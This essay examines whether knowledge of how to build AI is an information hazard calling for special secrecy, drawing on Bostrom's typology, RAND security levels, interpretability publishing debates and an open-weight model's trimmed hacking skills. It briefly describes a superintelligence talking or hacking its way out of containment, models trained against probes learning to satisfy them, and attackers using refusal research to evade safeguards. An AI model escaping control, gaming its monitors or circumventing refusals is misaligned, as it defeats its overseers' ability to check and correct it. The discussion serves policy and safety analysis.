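# Is AI knowledge an information hazard that calls for special secrecy?

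## What an information hazard is

An information hazard is a risk that comes from the spread of true information. Standard examples are the genetic sequence of a deadly virus and the blueprint of a nuclear weapon, which are dangerous because they are accurate. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, introduced the term and sorted these hazards into about thirty types. People who study dangerous research in biology and people who worry about artificial intelligence have since adopted the term.

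Knowledge of how to build AI is general, because a better training method may work for many systems and purposes. Some people conclude that such knowledge is a distinctive kind of hazard and calls for stricter secrecy than companies and scientists normally practise. Others think the secrecy would do more harm than the knowledge. Both sides use the concept of an information hazard, which is broader than its name suggests, and calling something an information hazard commits a person to less than the name implies.

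### The definition

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk arising from "the dissemination or the potential dissemination of (true) information" that may itself do harm or "enable some agent to cause harm". The wording goes back at least to a 2009 draft of the paper.

The bracketed "true" in Bostrom's definition excludes misinformation. A false report that a carcinogenic drug is safe can kill people, but Bostrom leaves such cases aside because the ways falsehoods cause harm are mostly obvious. Correction can also remedy misinformation, but not an information hazard such as an accurate genome. Bostrom also excludes speech that works as an act, such as a dictator's order to invade, because the harm comes from the command and not from anyone learning a fact.

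The phrase "potential dissemination" covers information that nobody has released. A laboratory that produces a dangerous result and locks it in a safe has still created a hazard, though presumably a smaller one than if it had published the result.

Convergence Analysis, a research group concerned with existential risks (threats to humanity's survival or long-term prospects), points out that an information hazard is only a risk of harm, so a paper on a plausibly dangerous technology can be one even if the technology turns out to be safe. The group suggests a weaker label, "potential information hazard", for cases where someone thinks there might be a risk but has no specific reason to believe there is one. On this usage, it is unhelpful to call all biological research an information hazard, because most findings in biology carry no danger that one can describe, and a label on the entire field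 doesn't distinguish the ones that do.

Finally, the harm may fall on people who never learn the information. Reading the smallpox genome does not harm the reader, but somebody could use it to build the virus and infect people who have never heard of the sequence.

Whether something counts as harm depends partly on whose side one takes. When the police find out where a criminal is hiding, the arrest that follows may be a good thing, and Bostrom would not call that possibility a risk. He allows, however, that it is an information hazard from the criminal's point of view. The same applies to every category he words in terms of "our" enemies and "our" competitors, so two rival states can each correctly describe the other's research as a hazard.

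### Information that harms the person who knows it

Many people use "infohazard" in a narrower sense, for information that hurts whoever learns it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, wants to reserve the word for this sense. His classic example in *Don't use 'infohazard' for collectively destructive info* is a spoiler, since a reader halfway through a novel might pay a penny not to hear the ending. He prefers another word, such as "sociohazard" or "exfohazard", for information that society would rather nobody had. Convergence Analysis keeps Bostrom's broad usage and treats information that harms the person who knows it as a subset, which it tentatively calls "knowledge hazards".

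The dispute over terminology matters mainly because Yudkowsky identified a real difference in incentives. He imagines a cheap way to make nuclear weapons from household materials. Knowing it would not hurt the average person, who might even profit by selling the secret. Self-interest leads people to avoid spoilers, but it does not stop them from learning a recipe that endangers everyone else, and it gives some people a reason to seek it out.

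Decision theory gives another ground for treating harm to the knower as the odder case. Suppose an agent must choose an action *a* without knowing the state of the world *w*, and can first look at some evidence *o* for free. Write *u* for how good the outcome is and E for an expected value. A standard result then holds:

E[ maxₐ E( u(a, w) | o ) ] ≥ maxₐ E( u(a, w) )

The left side is what the agent can expect if it looks first, and the right side is what it can expect if it doesn't. Looking cannot lower the expectation, because the agent can still ignore the evidence and do what it would have done anyway. The result assumes that the agent is ideally rational, that knowing does not itself harm the agent, and that nobody else reacts to what the agent knows.

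If any of these conditions fails, information can hurt the person who has it. A spoiler hurts because not knowing the ending was part of the pleasure. In the game of chicken, where two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses, a blindfolded driver has an advantage because the opponent can see that this driver cannot swerve reliably. Bostrom classes this as a "commitment hazard". The theorem does not cover cases where one person learns something and another suffers for it, and nearly all the worry about dangerous technology concerns such cases.

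### Secrets kept for profit

Trade secrets differ from information hazards, though the two overlap. Under the U.S. Code (2021), business or technical information is a trade secret only if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret and it has economic value because others do not generally know it. The Ninth Circuit's *23.16 Trade Secret—Defined*, a model instruction for American juries, splits the test into three steps, starting with whether the information is secret. Neither definition includes a test of harm to the public.

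A soft-drink formula can be a trade secret even if leaking it would endanger only its owner's profits. The smallpox genome is dangerous but can't be a trade secret, because it has been public for years. Trade secrets and information hazards overlap because losing the formula is a hazard for the company, which Bostrom calls an "intellectual property hazard". A company that cites information hazards when it withholds research may therefore mean a danger to the world or to its own market share.

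### Six ways for information to travel

Bostrom first sorts hazards by the form in which the information passes from one person to another.

A *data hazard* is a risk that comes from specific details, such as the genome of smallpox. Bostrom worries more about this genome as DNA synthesis machines become better and easier to obtain.

An *idea hazard* is a risk that comes from a general idea, even without the details. The idea of using a fission reaction to build a bomb may be all the guidance a well-prepared physicist needs to develop one. Sometimes a demonstration alone creates the risk. Once one country has exploded a nuclear bomb, every other country knows it can be done and has more reason to try.

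An *attention hazard* arises when someone draws notice to a potent idea that is already public. Bostrom reasons that an adversary faces a huge search because there are countless ways to do harm, and public worry about one of them shortens that search. In at least one documented case, in April 1999, Ayman al-Zawahiri, later the leader of al-Qaeda, wrote to a colleague about chemical and biological weapons. He remarked that his side had noticed these weapons, despite their danger, only "when the enemy drew our attention to them" by repeatedly voicing worry. According to the Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program*, the two men started a weapons programme the following month, after reading Western biomedical publications. Its budget was $2,000 to $4,000. The message is good evidence that expressions of alarm can start a search, though the budget suggests that such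 a search may still be far from producing a weapon.

Attention hazards are a problem for anyone who favours suppression, because trying to hide an idea suggests to others that it is valuable. In the 1980s *Spycatcher*, which Bostrom calls rather dull, became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it.

The other three modes are easier to overlook. A *template hazard* comes from a model that others can copy without anyone spelling it out, as when a competitor imitates the way of organising work that gives a firm its edge. A *signalling hazard* comes from what communicating reveals about the communicator. Serious academics may avoid a subject that attracts cranks, for fear of looking like cranks themselves, and leave an important subject unstudied. An *evocation hazard* comes from how something is told, since a vivid account can stir up states of mind that a dry one would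 not. Bostrom's example of a recovering alcoholic who reads a loving description of a 1990 Pomerol seems to fit this mode, although Bostrom classifies it by its effect, as a temptation hazard.

### What the information does

The second way of sorting hazards, by effect, cuts across the first. Three of its categories carry most of the argument about dangerous technology.

An *enemy hazard* exists when an enemy or potential enemy becomes stronger by obtaining information, and so poses a greater threat to us. A *competitiveness hazard* exists when a competitor becomes stronger by obtaining information, and so weakens our competitive position. This can happen without anyone intending harm, as when a rival applicant gets a job because they knew more. A *development hazard* exists when progress in a field of knowledge increases technological, organisational or economic capabilities, which can have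 bad consequences "independently of any particular extant competitive context".

Bostrom classifies the risk from a technology by where the harm comes from. The risk is an enemy or competitiveness hazard if the technology endangers us by strengthening a rival relative to us. It is a development hazard if the technology is likely to cause a severe accident or lends itself to abuse by all sorts of individuals, groups and states. Soviet possession of American bomb designs was an enemy hazard for the United States. The danger of an all-out nuclear exchange, which Bostrom thinks could have killed more than a billion civilians, was a development hazard because advances in physics had created it for everybody. He admits that the boundary is vague and that one technology can pose both kinds of risk.

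Keeping the information secret from the enemy is enough, in principle, to protect against an enemy hazard. Secrecy may achieve little against a development hazard, because the capability can cause harm even when only its discoverers have it.

Enemy hazards also give a country reasons to be careful about its own research, since spies can steal the blueprints of weapons it invents. Bostrom describes conditions under which the leading country should hold back even if a new weapon would not favour its enemies in particular. Suppose that leaks increase with the size of the lead, so that no country can keep secret more than about one generation of weapons beyond its enemy's level. Inventing new generations faster then doesn't lengthen the lead, and only brings both sides sooner to a point where wars are more destructive. Or suppose that the technology has a ceiling, as the hydrogen bomb may nearly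 be for weapons of deterrence. The leader eventually runs out of things to invent and the follower catches up, so a leader who wants to stay ahead for as long as possible should advance as slowly as it can while keeping an acceptable lead.

These conclusions depend on Bostrom's assumptions about leakage, which he does not measure. He also gives the opposite case, in which a leader whose discoveries all leak eventually may still keep a few steps ahead by producing a steady stream of them.

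Development hazards can come from research with no harmful aim. The physicists who worked out quantum theory were not designing a bomb, and Bostrom says that advances in medicine or farming that save infants' lives carry a risk of overpopulation. He lists artificial intelligence, biotechnology and nanotechnology among the fields that might produce such hazards. He adds that a development that carries a risk is not necessarily bad on balance.

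The remaining groups have less to do with weapons. Information can damage markets. If people learn about their future health from genetic tests and insurers aren't allowed to see the results, those who expect to fall ill buy more insurance, premiums rise, and healthy people leave. In the extreme case, the market collapses. Information can also lead people into error. In one experiment, people who had watched a wheel of fortune stop at a high number gave higher estimates of how many countries there are in Africa. It can spoil something of value, such as a dying mother's last days if she learns that her son has been killed in a war. Another group covers information systems, such as a government database that works as intended but later passes to a worse government.

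Bostrom lists openness as a separate hazard. He cites a study of the US Federal Reserve's monetary policy committee, in which publishing detailed transcripts stifled dissent and seemed to lower the quality of debate.

### What to do about a hazard

Bostrom's typology is too broad to be a case for secrecy, and he does not offer it as one. He does not estimate how common or serious the harms are, or weigh them against the benefits of information. In many cases, he writes, "the best response is no response". The benefits may be so large that society still invests too little in finding and spreading information, even counting every hazard. Ignorance also has dangers, and they are often greater than those of information.

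When a hazard does deserve a response, suppression (by bans, censorship, disinformation, encryption or secrecy) is one option among several. People can insure against some information risks. They can also put less money and effort into discovering certain kinds of information, which doesn't require censorship. If the danger comes from partial information, releasing more may solve the problem. A change of policy elsewhere can also help. For example, publicly funded health care removes the problem that genetic testing creates in insurance markets, without hiding any test results. Sometimes it is enough to choose a better format or context for the information.

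Bostrom is wary of the people who restrict information, noting that such restrictions have often served special interests. He quotes the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz, who held that openness serves even military strength better than secrecy.

Bostrom closes with two broad attitudes and doesn't choose between them. The first is that universities should give up their unquestioning devotion to truth and consider, field by field, what to promote, leave alone or impede. Outsiders would take part, because scholars are very likely to favour their own subjects. The second is that people do better to stay committed to free inquiry even though true information sometimes causes harm, because free inquiry has brought such benefits and attempts to curb it are so dangerous. He remarks that the strongest argument for the second may itself rest on an information hazard, since norms of truthful inquiry are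 fragile and a habit of making convenient exceptions could erode them.

Justifying secrecy about an information hazard therefore requires estimates that the typology does not contain: how bad the harm would be, how likely it is, how soon somebody else would have found the same thing, and what would be lost by keeping it secret.

### AI terms and two grades of secrecy

One form of AI information at issue is *algorithmic insight*. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study from the American research organisation RAND, uses the term for novel techniques, methods and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. Examples include the transformer, the network design behind most modern general-purpose models, and reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgements of a trained model's answers to improve the model. The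 term excludes raw data and general knowledge of machine learning that is already public.

*Model weights*, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, are also distinct from insights. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes them as parameters for the strength of the connections in a neural network. Someone who steals the file of weights can run the model at once on suitable hardware, whereas someone who steals an insight still needs engineers, data and *compute* (the computing power used to train or run AI) to train a model.

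A *frontier lab* is an organisation that develops models at or near the highest capability of the day, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) finds no agreed definition of "frontier AI": some definitions compare a model's capability with that of the best existing models, some add a capacity for severe harm, and governments tend to set a threshold of training compute.

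Labs already keep secrets, as other companies do. *Ordinary secrecy* covers trade secrecy, confidentiality agreements and normal corporate security. *Special secrecy measures* go further. For example, a state might classify research, researchers might have to submit papers for review before publication, or an employer might isolate its researchers from the outside world.

Ordinary secrecy ends somewhere around the third of the five levels of protection that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe, each meant to withstand a more capable thief than the last. The first two levels consist of basic security and good industry practice, and impose little burden. The third adds formal classification of data, programmes against insider threats and divided networks, and a company can probably manage it and still look like a company. The top two could require isolated facilities, vetting of staff to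 government standards, and limits on remote work, travel and communication, and some of these steps might need a government's help.

A lab has commercial reasons for ordinary secrecy whether or not its insights endanger anyone. Special measures slow its research and restrict its staff, and commercial advantage alone will seldom justify those burdens, so the argument for special measures has to rest on preventing harm to other people.

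## Which kinds of hazard AI research creates

Anyone who defends secrecy as a way to prevent harm has to say what the harm is. Bostrom's typology of information hazards appears to have an entry for AI. His summary table lists "artificial intelligence hazard" under risks from information technology systems, next to the failure and misuse of information infrastructure. LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI risk, reproduces the table and his definition on its page about information hazards, but not the paragraphs that qualify them. Someone who reads only that page could easily conclude that AI has its own category of information hazard, related to computer viruses and bank software crashes.

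In the text of the paper, however, Bostrom declines to count artificial intelligence hazards as information system hazards, apart from special cases such as a virus that infects an AI's operating system. He defines an information system hazard as one that arises when inputs or interactions make a computer system behave badly. An artificial intelligence hazard is a threat that comes mainly from a program's cognitive sophistication, not from any machinery it controls at the start. His example is a superintelligence, an AI that reasons better than any human, which can communicate only by text with human gatekeepers but talks or hacks its way out. He explains the exclusion in a footnote, where he says that the human brain is in a sense an information system too, and that a category covering everything intelligence can do would be too mixed to be illuminating.

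AI risk enters Bostrom's typology of information hazards "in the same ways as any risk relating to potentially dangerous technological development". That makes it mainly a development hazard, like the risks from nuclear physics and biotechnology, though a leak to a rival or an enemy can add another kind of hazard. Bostrom gives AI no special status here, and anyone who thinks its generality justifies one needs a further argument. He also notes that AI pioneers may benefit from advances in neuroscience, probability theory and semiconductor physics, which makes it hard to separate the research that contributes to the hazard from the research that doesn't.

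### A dangerous system and the knowledge to build one

The superintelligence in the example would be dangerous even if nobody outside the laboratory learned how it worked. The threat depends on the system's capabilities and goals, and on how well its operators control it. Knowledge of how to build such a system does no harm until somebody acts on it, but people the discoverers never meet can use it to build many such systems.

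Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate the difference with reinforcement learning from human feedback. A thief who obtained the core techniques before publication would have had no model to run, but could have made any language model they trained far more usable. The advantage would have carried over to every later generation of models.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that stolen model weights can reveal some of the algorithmic innovations behind the model. Someone who steals one system may therefore gain part of the knowledge needed to build others.

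### How AI results travel

A training recipe is the clearest data hazard in AI research. "Data" here covers more than the text or images a model learns from. The recipe for a large model may include tens of thousands of lines of pipeline code, with settings found by expensive trial and error. A competitor gains little from knowing only that the recipe exists.

The transformer is closer to an idea hazard. It replaced the step-by-step processing of earlier language networks with attention, which relates all parts of a text to one another in parallel. A competent engineer can understand the idea from a short explanation. Participants in a workshop that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues held in 2025 said that an insight of this sort could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is also an idea one can state in a sentence, but making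 it work well depends on details such as the choice of learning algorithm, which can greatly affect stability. Those details are again a data hazard.

Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering, and the public demonstration that they worked created a hazard. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the concept as an example of an insight that outsiders notice easily, unlike a training trick that leaves no visible trace. The demonstration was an idea hazard because, like the first nuclear explosion, it showed that the idea worked. It was arguably an attention hazard as well. Researchers had already published ways of prompting models to reason in steps and of training other models to check the steps, and the demonstration showed everyone that this part of a huge literature was worth funding.

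A lab's way of organising research can be a template hazard. Rivals might copy how its managers divide computing power among teams, or how soon they abandon a failing experiment. They could learn these habits by hiring a former employee, without obtaining any secret documents.

A single result can fit several of these labels. The same recipe can exist as code, in internal documents and in the memories of the people who wrote it, so a thief can copy the files or persuade one of those people to describe it. For this reason, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues don't assign each type of insight its own security measure.

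### Who gains, and what would help

The kind of hazard a result creates depends on who obtains it and whom that harms. A training recipe that leaks to a rival firm creates a competitiveness hazard for the lab that wrote it, and one that leaks to a hostile state creates an enemy hazard for the lab's country. If the lab publishes the recipe and every developer reaches dangerous capabilities faster, publication has created a development hazard. One act can create several of these hazards at once. When researchers at Google published the transformer in 2017, they strengthened Google's competitors and also sped up the whole field.

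Bostrom lists several ways a firm can protect its information from competitors, including patents, copyright, non-disclosure agreements and pay schemes that discourage staff from leaving. Patents don't keep an invention secret, because the inventor has to disclose it in return for the right to stop others from using it. This may work well against a rival firm in the same jurisdiction, but a hostile state can read the patent and ignore it.

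An enemy hazard calls for counter-intelligence and, if the stakes are high enough, special secrecy measures. Sometimes it also calls for not inventing something. Bostrom suggests that the United States might avoid developing electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics, because it relies on electronics more than its adversaries do and would lose most if everyone had them. The same reasoning could apply to an AI technique that threatened its inventor's country more than that country's rivals.

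The value of keeping a development hazard secret depends on whether the danger is abuse or an accident. Secrecy can reduce abuse by keeping methods from people who might misuse them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that many methods for improving a model after its main training are cheap and simple enough that a small team or even one person could use them to strengthen a publicly available model, perhaps in a dangerous direction.

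Secrecy does much less to prevent accidents. If a lab builds a model it can't control, the model is dangerous whether or not a rival knows how to build it. Secrecy might delay others who would make the same mistake, but the lab itself needs better testing and control, slower progress, or a decision not to pursue some lines of work. Bostrom cites the technologist Bill Joy, who argued in 2000 for giving up selected research in AI, nanotechnology and biotechnology. Whether or not one accepts Joy's proposal, it addresses a danger that secrecy would leave in place.

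Harm to a lab is also a poor guide to harm to the public. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that the spread of a broad improvement in AI usually hurts the firm that found it, but they call its net effect on society "a complex and highly contested question". For narrower techniques, they think the effect on society depends on the field, since better medical reasoning and easier weapons development have very different consequences.

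### A safety result that also improves capabilities

Safety research may also create hazards. The difficult cases come from interpretability, which tries to understand what a model has learned and why it behaves as it does. Mechanistic interpretability studies the model's internal computations, partly in the hope of catching deception that would not show in the model's outward behaviour.

In 2022 researchers at Anthropic described induction heads, parts of a language model that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict that whatever followed it then will follow again. The designers of H3, a network meant to handle long texts with less computation than a transformer, later credited this work as an inspiration. The essay *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* concludes that H3 would probably do little to bring advanced AI closer, but takes the episode as a reason to keep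 most good interpretability research unpublished. One respondent objected that no advance inspired by interpretability was known to have reached the best models, but conceded that a single one that did could matter a great deal.

A more recent result has a more direct link to training. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, used interpretability to train a language model with 12 billion parameters to make fewer false claims. They work at Goodfire, an interpretability company. Their method relies on probes, small classifiers that read a concept from a model's internal activity:

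1. One probe finds the factual claims in the model's answer, and a second estimates how likely each claim is to be false.
2. The model looks again at each suspect claim and decides whether to keep, retract or correct it.
3. Further probes, trained to imitate the verdicts of a larger model with web search, score the retraction or correction.
4. Reinforcement learning adjusts the model to earn higher scores.

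With the probes running and the best of 32 attempts used for each repair, the system was 58% less likely to state falsehoods than the original model. Only about 10 of those 58 points came from the model making fewer false claims in the first place. Scoring a repair cost roughly a ninetieth of what it would have cost with the larger model.

This is a safety result, since a model that admits its errors is easier to trust. Any developer would also want it as an inexpensive way to train models on tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* presents a single approach as a route to both more efficient learning and closer control over what a model learns.

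*Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, by Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan (2023), collects arguments on both sides. One argument for publishing is that far more people work on making AI capable than on understanding it, so a paper that draws newcomers into interpretability may help the smaller field more. In a comment on the essay, one reader also argues for publishing by comparing interpretability software to early cars, which became good through thousands of small changes by people who used them. On this view, advancing AI capabilities by six months would be worthwhile if everyone could then look inside their models. Stephen Casper, a safety researcher, adds that many techniques for making a model easier to understand make it perform worse, and that these are especially worth publishing.

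The track record also favours openness, though less than it seems to. Hobbhahn and Chan find that most advances in capability came from high-level insights and trial and error, and very few from studying the insides of particular networks. But they suspect that interpretability is useful for capabilities in proportion to its usefulness for safety, so it may have contributed little to capabilities only because its tools were weak. A contributor named Lucius thinks real safety would require understanding language models well enough to write one by hand that is about as good as GPT-2, a model from 2019. He expects that anyone with that understanding could also build far stronger systems. Hobbhahn and Chan also warn that a few publications will have most of the impact, so a researcher whose past papers were harmless can infer little from them about the next one.

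Another objection to publishing work like Goodfire's is that it could deprive other developers of a way to check their models. Critics in the online discussion *Goodfire and training on interpretability* argue that training a model against an interpretability technique eventually degrades the technique, because the model learns to satisfy the probe. Prasad and colleagues ran their reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model, and Goodfire reports that the probe could still detect false claims in the trained model. This is encouraging, but the evidence covers only one behaviour in one fairly small model. Goodfire also proposes using some techniques for training and reserving others for testing, but admits that such solutions are still hypothetical.

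Interpretability has a second kind of dual use, which calls for a different response. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that publishing how a model refuses dangerous requests can help an attacker avoid triggering the refusal. They recommend that researchers work with the developer to fix such a weakness before publishing the details, and withhold the details where the harm warrants it. They oppose restricting interpretability research as such, because openness allows others to replicate results and find hidden failures. This is a good answer to the worry about attacks on existing models, but it doesn't settle the worry about faster progress, because a developer can't undo the spread of a better training method once it is published.

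Hobbhahn and Chan recommend showing results with high potential to improve capabilities to a few trusted people and organisations first, and publishing other results widely. It is difficult to judge which results are which. A commenter on *A note about differential technological development* observes that most of the supposed safety benefits lie in the future, so researchers can reach any conclusion they like, and will tend to conclude that their own work does more good than harm. Reviewers with no stake in the paper would help make this judgment.

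The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, another contributor to Hobbhahn and Chan's essay, thinks that tracing every indirect effect leads to paralysis. He would ask whether a result directly helps capabilities work without adding to anyone's understanding of models. Few interpretability papers do this, and the evidence so far supports publishing most of them. Goodfire's method helps with both capabilities and understanding. Nanda had already said that this kind of work was likely to advance capabilities and safety together, and that it was important to do anyway.

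If a lab that builds frontier models keeps such a result private, the hazard remains, because the lab could use the better training method itself while other developers went without the safety benefit. Nate Soares, who contributed the most restrictive view in the essay, would have interpretability researchers share results freely among themselves but not with the wider world. They would also promise not to use the results to advance capabilities, a condition that ordinary corporate secrecy lacks.

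## The argument that general AI knowledge is a special hazard

In Bostrom's typology, AI research is one development hazard among several. People who want stricter secrecy for it than for physics or biology have to show what sets it apart. Their case starts from the generality of AI knowledge, and in full it has six premises:

1. AI insights are general, because one technique can improve many kinds of system for many purposes.
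2. Someone with an insight can build many systems, whereas someone with a finished model can only use that model.
3. Insights are compact, so they spread easily, and nobody can recall them afterwards.
4. Withholding details doesn't remove the harmful uses, because the same knowledge serves good and bad purposes.
5. Advanced AI could do extreme harm.
6. Progress in AI speeds up further AI research, so each insight brings later ones sooner.

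The argument's conclusion is that AI knowledge differs from other dangerous knowledge and needs special secrecy. Most of the premises are at least partly true, but the inference from them to secrecy is weaker than any single premise.

### How general the insights are

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use "transferability" for how easily an insight carries over to other families of models, hardware, tasks or kinds of data. The transformer is highly transferable, since its inventors built it for translation and engineers have since used it for images, speech and protein structures. Other insights are narrow, such as a way to fit a model's working memory onto one make of chip. A secrecy rule for the whole field would therefore cover many techniques that are no more general than an improvement to a car engine.

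Generality also gives reasons against secrecy. A technique that helps with every task helps with medicine as well as weapons, so hiding it forgoes more benefits. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, some insights give their owner an advantage for only weeks and others for years, depending partly on how soon somebody else finds them. Every developer has a reason to look for the most general insights, so these probably have the most people searching for them and may stay secret for less time.

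### Building many systems and using one

The contrast between insights and weights is the best-supported part of the argument. A thief can run stolen weights as they are, but can reuse a stolen insight in model after model, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call a "generative advantage". They conclude that certain insights are in some respects more strategically valuable than any single model, because such insights amount to "the capacity to build frontier AI, not merely to use a particular instance".

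They also give figures for how much insights contribute. Between 2012 and 2023, the compute that a language model needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, which means it fell by a factor of 2^(12/8), or nearly three, each year. The compute that developers used to train frontier models was growing about fivefold a year. The two factors multiply, so *effective compute* (compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it) was growing roughly fifteenfold a year.

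At that rate, a developer using methods three years out of date would need more than twenty times as much compute as a rival to get the same result. But much of the progress in those years was published, so the figure measures how much the insights are worth, not how much a thief could have stolen.

Whether an insight is more dangerous than a model's weights depends on who obtains them. A small terrorist group that couldn't train a model would gain far more from the weights, while a state with its own data centres might prefer the insight. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add that a group unable to use a stolen insight could still sell it to someone who can.

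The contrast also understates what someone can do with a model's weights. Unlike a bomb, which its owner can use only once, a general model can be adapted to many purposes, and one that is good at programming can help build its successor.

### Spread and recall

The weight file of a very large model may hold trillions of numbers, whereas the idea of the transformer can be explained in a short conversation. A full training recipe takes longer to explain, but Brass-Gershovich and colleagues see no strong correlation between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to defend, so a lab can't count on its most important ideas being the ones that take long to explain.

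Nobody can take back an insight, but the same is true of every other discovery. Bostrom writes in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), a paper about technology in general, that "we can invent but we cannot un-invent." Nobody can take back a published virus genome, or the weights of a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

A leaked genome is worse than a leaked AI insight in one respect, because a lethal sequence stays lethal while a training method loses its competitive value when developers find a better one. That may somewhat reassure a lab that worries about rivals, but it doesn't reduce the risk from what everybody can build, since the old method still works and the new one works better.

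### Whether anyone can separate the harmful uses

In *ASI existential risk* (ASI means artificial superintelligence), the physicist Michael Nielsen (2025) makes the fullest argument that good and bad uses of knowledge are inseparable. "Deep understanding of reality is intrinsically dual use," he writes. His main example is quantum mechanics, which led to semiconductors, new materials and much of molecular biology, but also helped lead to nuclear weapons. He thinks nobody could have had the benefits without the danger.

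Nielsen then applies the point to AI, arguing that people will build systems to seek out truths because truths are useful, and that those systems will also uncover related truths that are dangerous. Developers can train a system to refuse dangerous requests, but they must first agree on where to draw the line, and armies and some open-source groups will draw it elsewhere. "Understand reality as deeply as possible" is a clearer goal, so Nielsen infers that an unrestricted system will always be easier to build than a restricted one.

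On the podcast of the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with extreme risks from technology, Nielsen said the dual-use claim is to some extent "an empirical fact" about history. History supports the claim that deep understanding creates dangerous possibilities, but it gives less support to the claim that withholding details is useless. Quantum mechanics has been in textbooks for generations, yet someone who has read them still can't build a bomb without a design and several kilograms of fissile material.

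Nielsen is also writing about the knowledge that AI might produce, not directly about knowledge of how to build AI. A better training method contains no virology, and it becomes dangerous only if somebody uses it to train a capable model, the model helps work out how to make a weapon, and somebody makes and uses the weapon.

An experiment by Moonshot, a Chinese lab, bears on the narrower question of whether a developer can build a generally capable model without one dangerous skill. In October 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro as an open-weight model, which anyone may download. During its development, the model had become steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot traced this to security material in the general training data and security tasks among the reinforcement learning exercises. The company removed both, kept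 the general programming tasks, and compared the result with a version trained with both left in.

The test used recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, a short hint and the compiled program, and had three attempts to make the program run arbitrary code. The version with the security data solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81%. The predecessor, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%, according to Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026).

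The removal doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But it took away only 9.5 of the 57 points that the model would otherwise have gained over K3, or about a sixth. The rest remained, presumably because exploiting a flaw takes much the same skill as ordinary programming. Both require reading code, guessing where it goes wrong, and testing the guess over many steps.

Government tests also found a large improvement. In a test published by NIST, the US standards agency, British and American evaluators had Kimi K3 attack a simulated corporate network. It reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5. The UK's AI Security Institute later tested K3.1 Pro on three new simulated networks and found that it did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, a frontier model in June 2026 (*Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*,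 2026).

Moonshot's result is good evidence that removing hazardous data does not remove a hazardous skill when the skill is close to one that developers want. It doesn't show that hazardous skills can never be separated from useful ones. K3.1 Pro is K3 with further training, so it probably kept what K3 had learned about security, and filtering the data from the start might have removed more. Virology is also much further from programming than hacking is, so removing it from training might achieve more with fewer drawbacks. But users of an open-weight model can restore what its developer removed. Nielsen cites work by the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that a few hundred dollars of extra training made an open model far more helpful to someone trying to produce a pandemic agent.

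Moonshot also did not test what happens when a lab publishes a method. Supporters of secrecy could still find some support in the result. K3.1 Pro differed from K3 mainly in having much more reinforcement learning, across hundreds of kinds of task, so a general method may have improved its hacking ability more than the security data did. But nobody isolated the effect of that method, as Moonshot did for the data.

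Moonshot defended the release on different grounds. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (Baptista, 2026) reports that the company said it did not aim to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability" with open weights. It also argued that open models help more organisations find flaws in their own software. According to Moonshot, an open model from the Chinese lab DeepSeek had scored 85.7% on the same test. If so, attackers could already get a slightly better tool elsewhere, and holding back K3.1 Pro would have denied them little.

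### Extreme harm and the vulnerable world

To show how AI could do extreme harm, Nielsen imagines a member of a doomsday cult who asks a superintelligence for an airborne virus that spreads like measles and kills like Ebola. One such cult, the Japanese group Aum Shinrikyo, had more than 10,000 recruits in the 1990s and, by one historian's account, enough sarin to kill over four million people. Its attacks killed dozens. Nielsen fears that AI would give such groups the competence they have so far lacked.

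The scenario is an instance of Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), and nobody has yet drawn a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. The hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition".

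This condition has three features. States can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from committing terrible crimes. The world has no reliable way to solve global problems when vital national interests are at stake. And people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a drop in global GDP of more than half that lasts over a decade.

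For a weapon that individuals can use, the expected number of attackers is N × p, where N is the number of people able to use it and p is the fraction of them who would. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would be willing to attack and impossible to deter. At a rate of one in a million, if only 10,000 specialists can make the weapon and they are no more likely to attack than anyone else, the expected number of attackers is 0.01. If all eight billion people can make it, the number is 8,000. AI could raise N by doing the work that now requires a specialist.

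Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The hypothesis isn't mainly about AI. He counts scientific ideas among the possible black balls, and suggests that strings connect some of the balls, so that pulling one out drags others along. On this picture, a general AI insight is tied to an unusual number of other balls.

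Nielsen concedes that his worry is about the destructive use of scientific ingenuity in general. He singles out AI because a superintelligence might quickly find "recipes for ruin" (cheap and easy ways to kill most of humanity) that people would otherwise take centuries to discover or never find.

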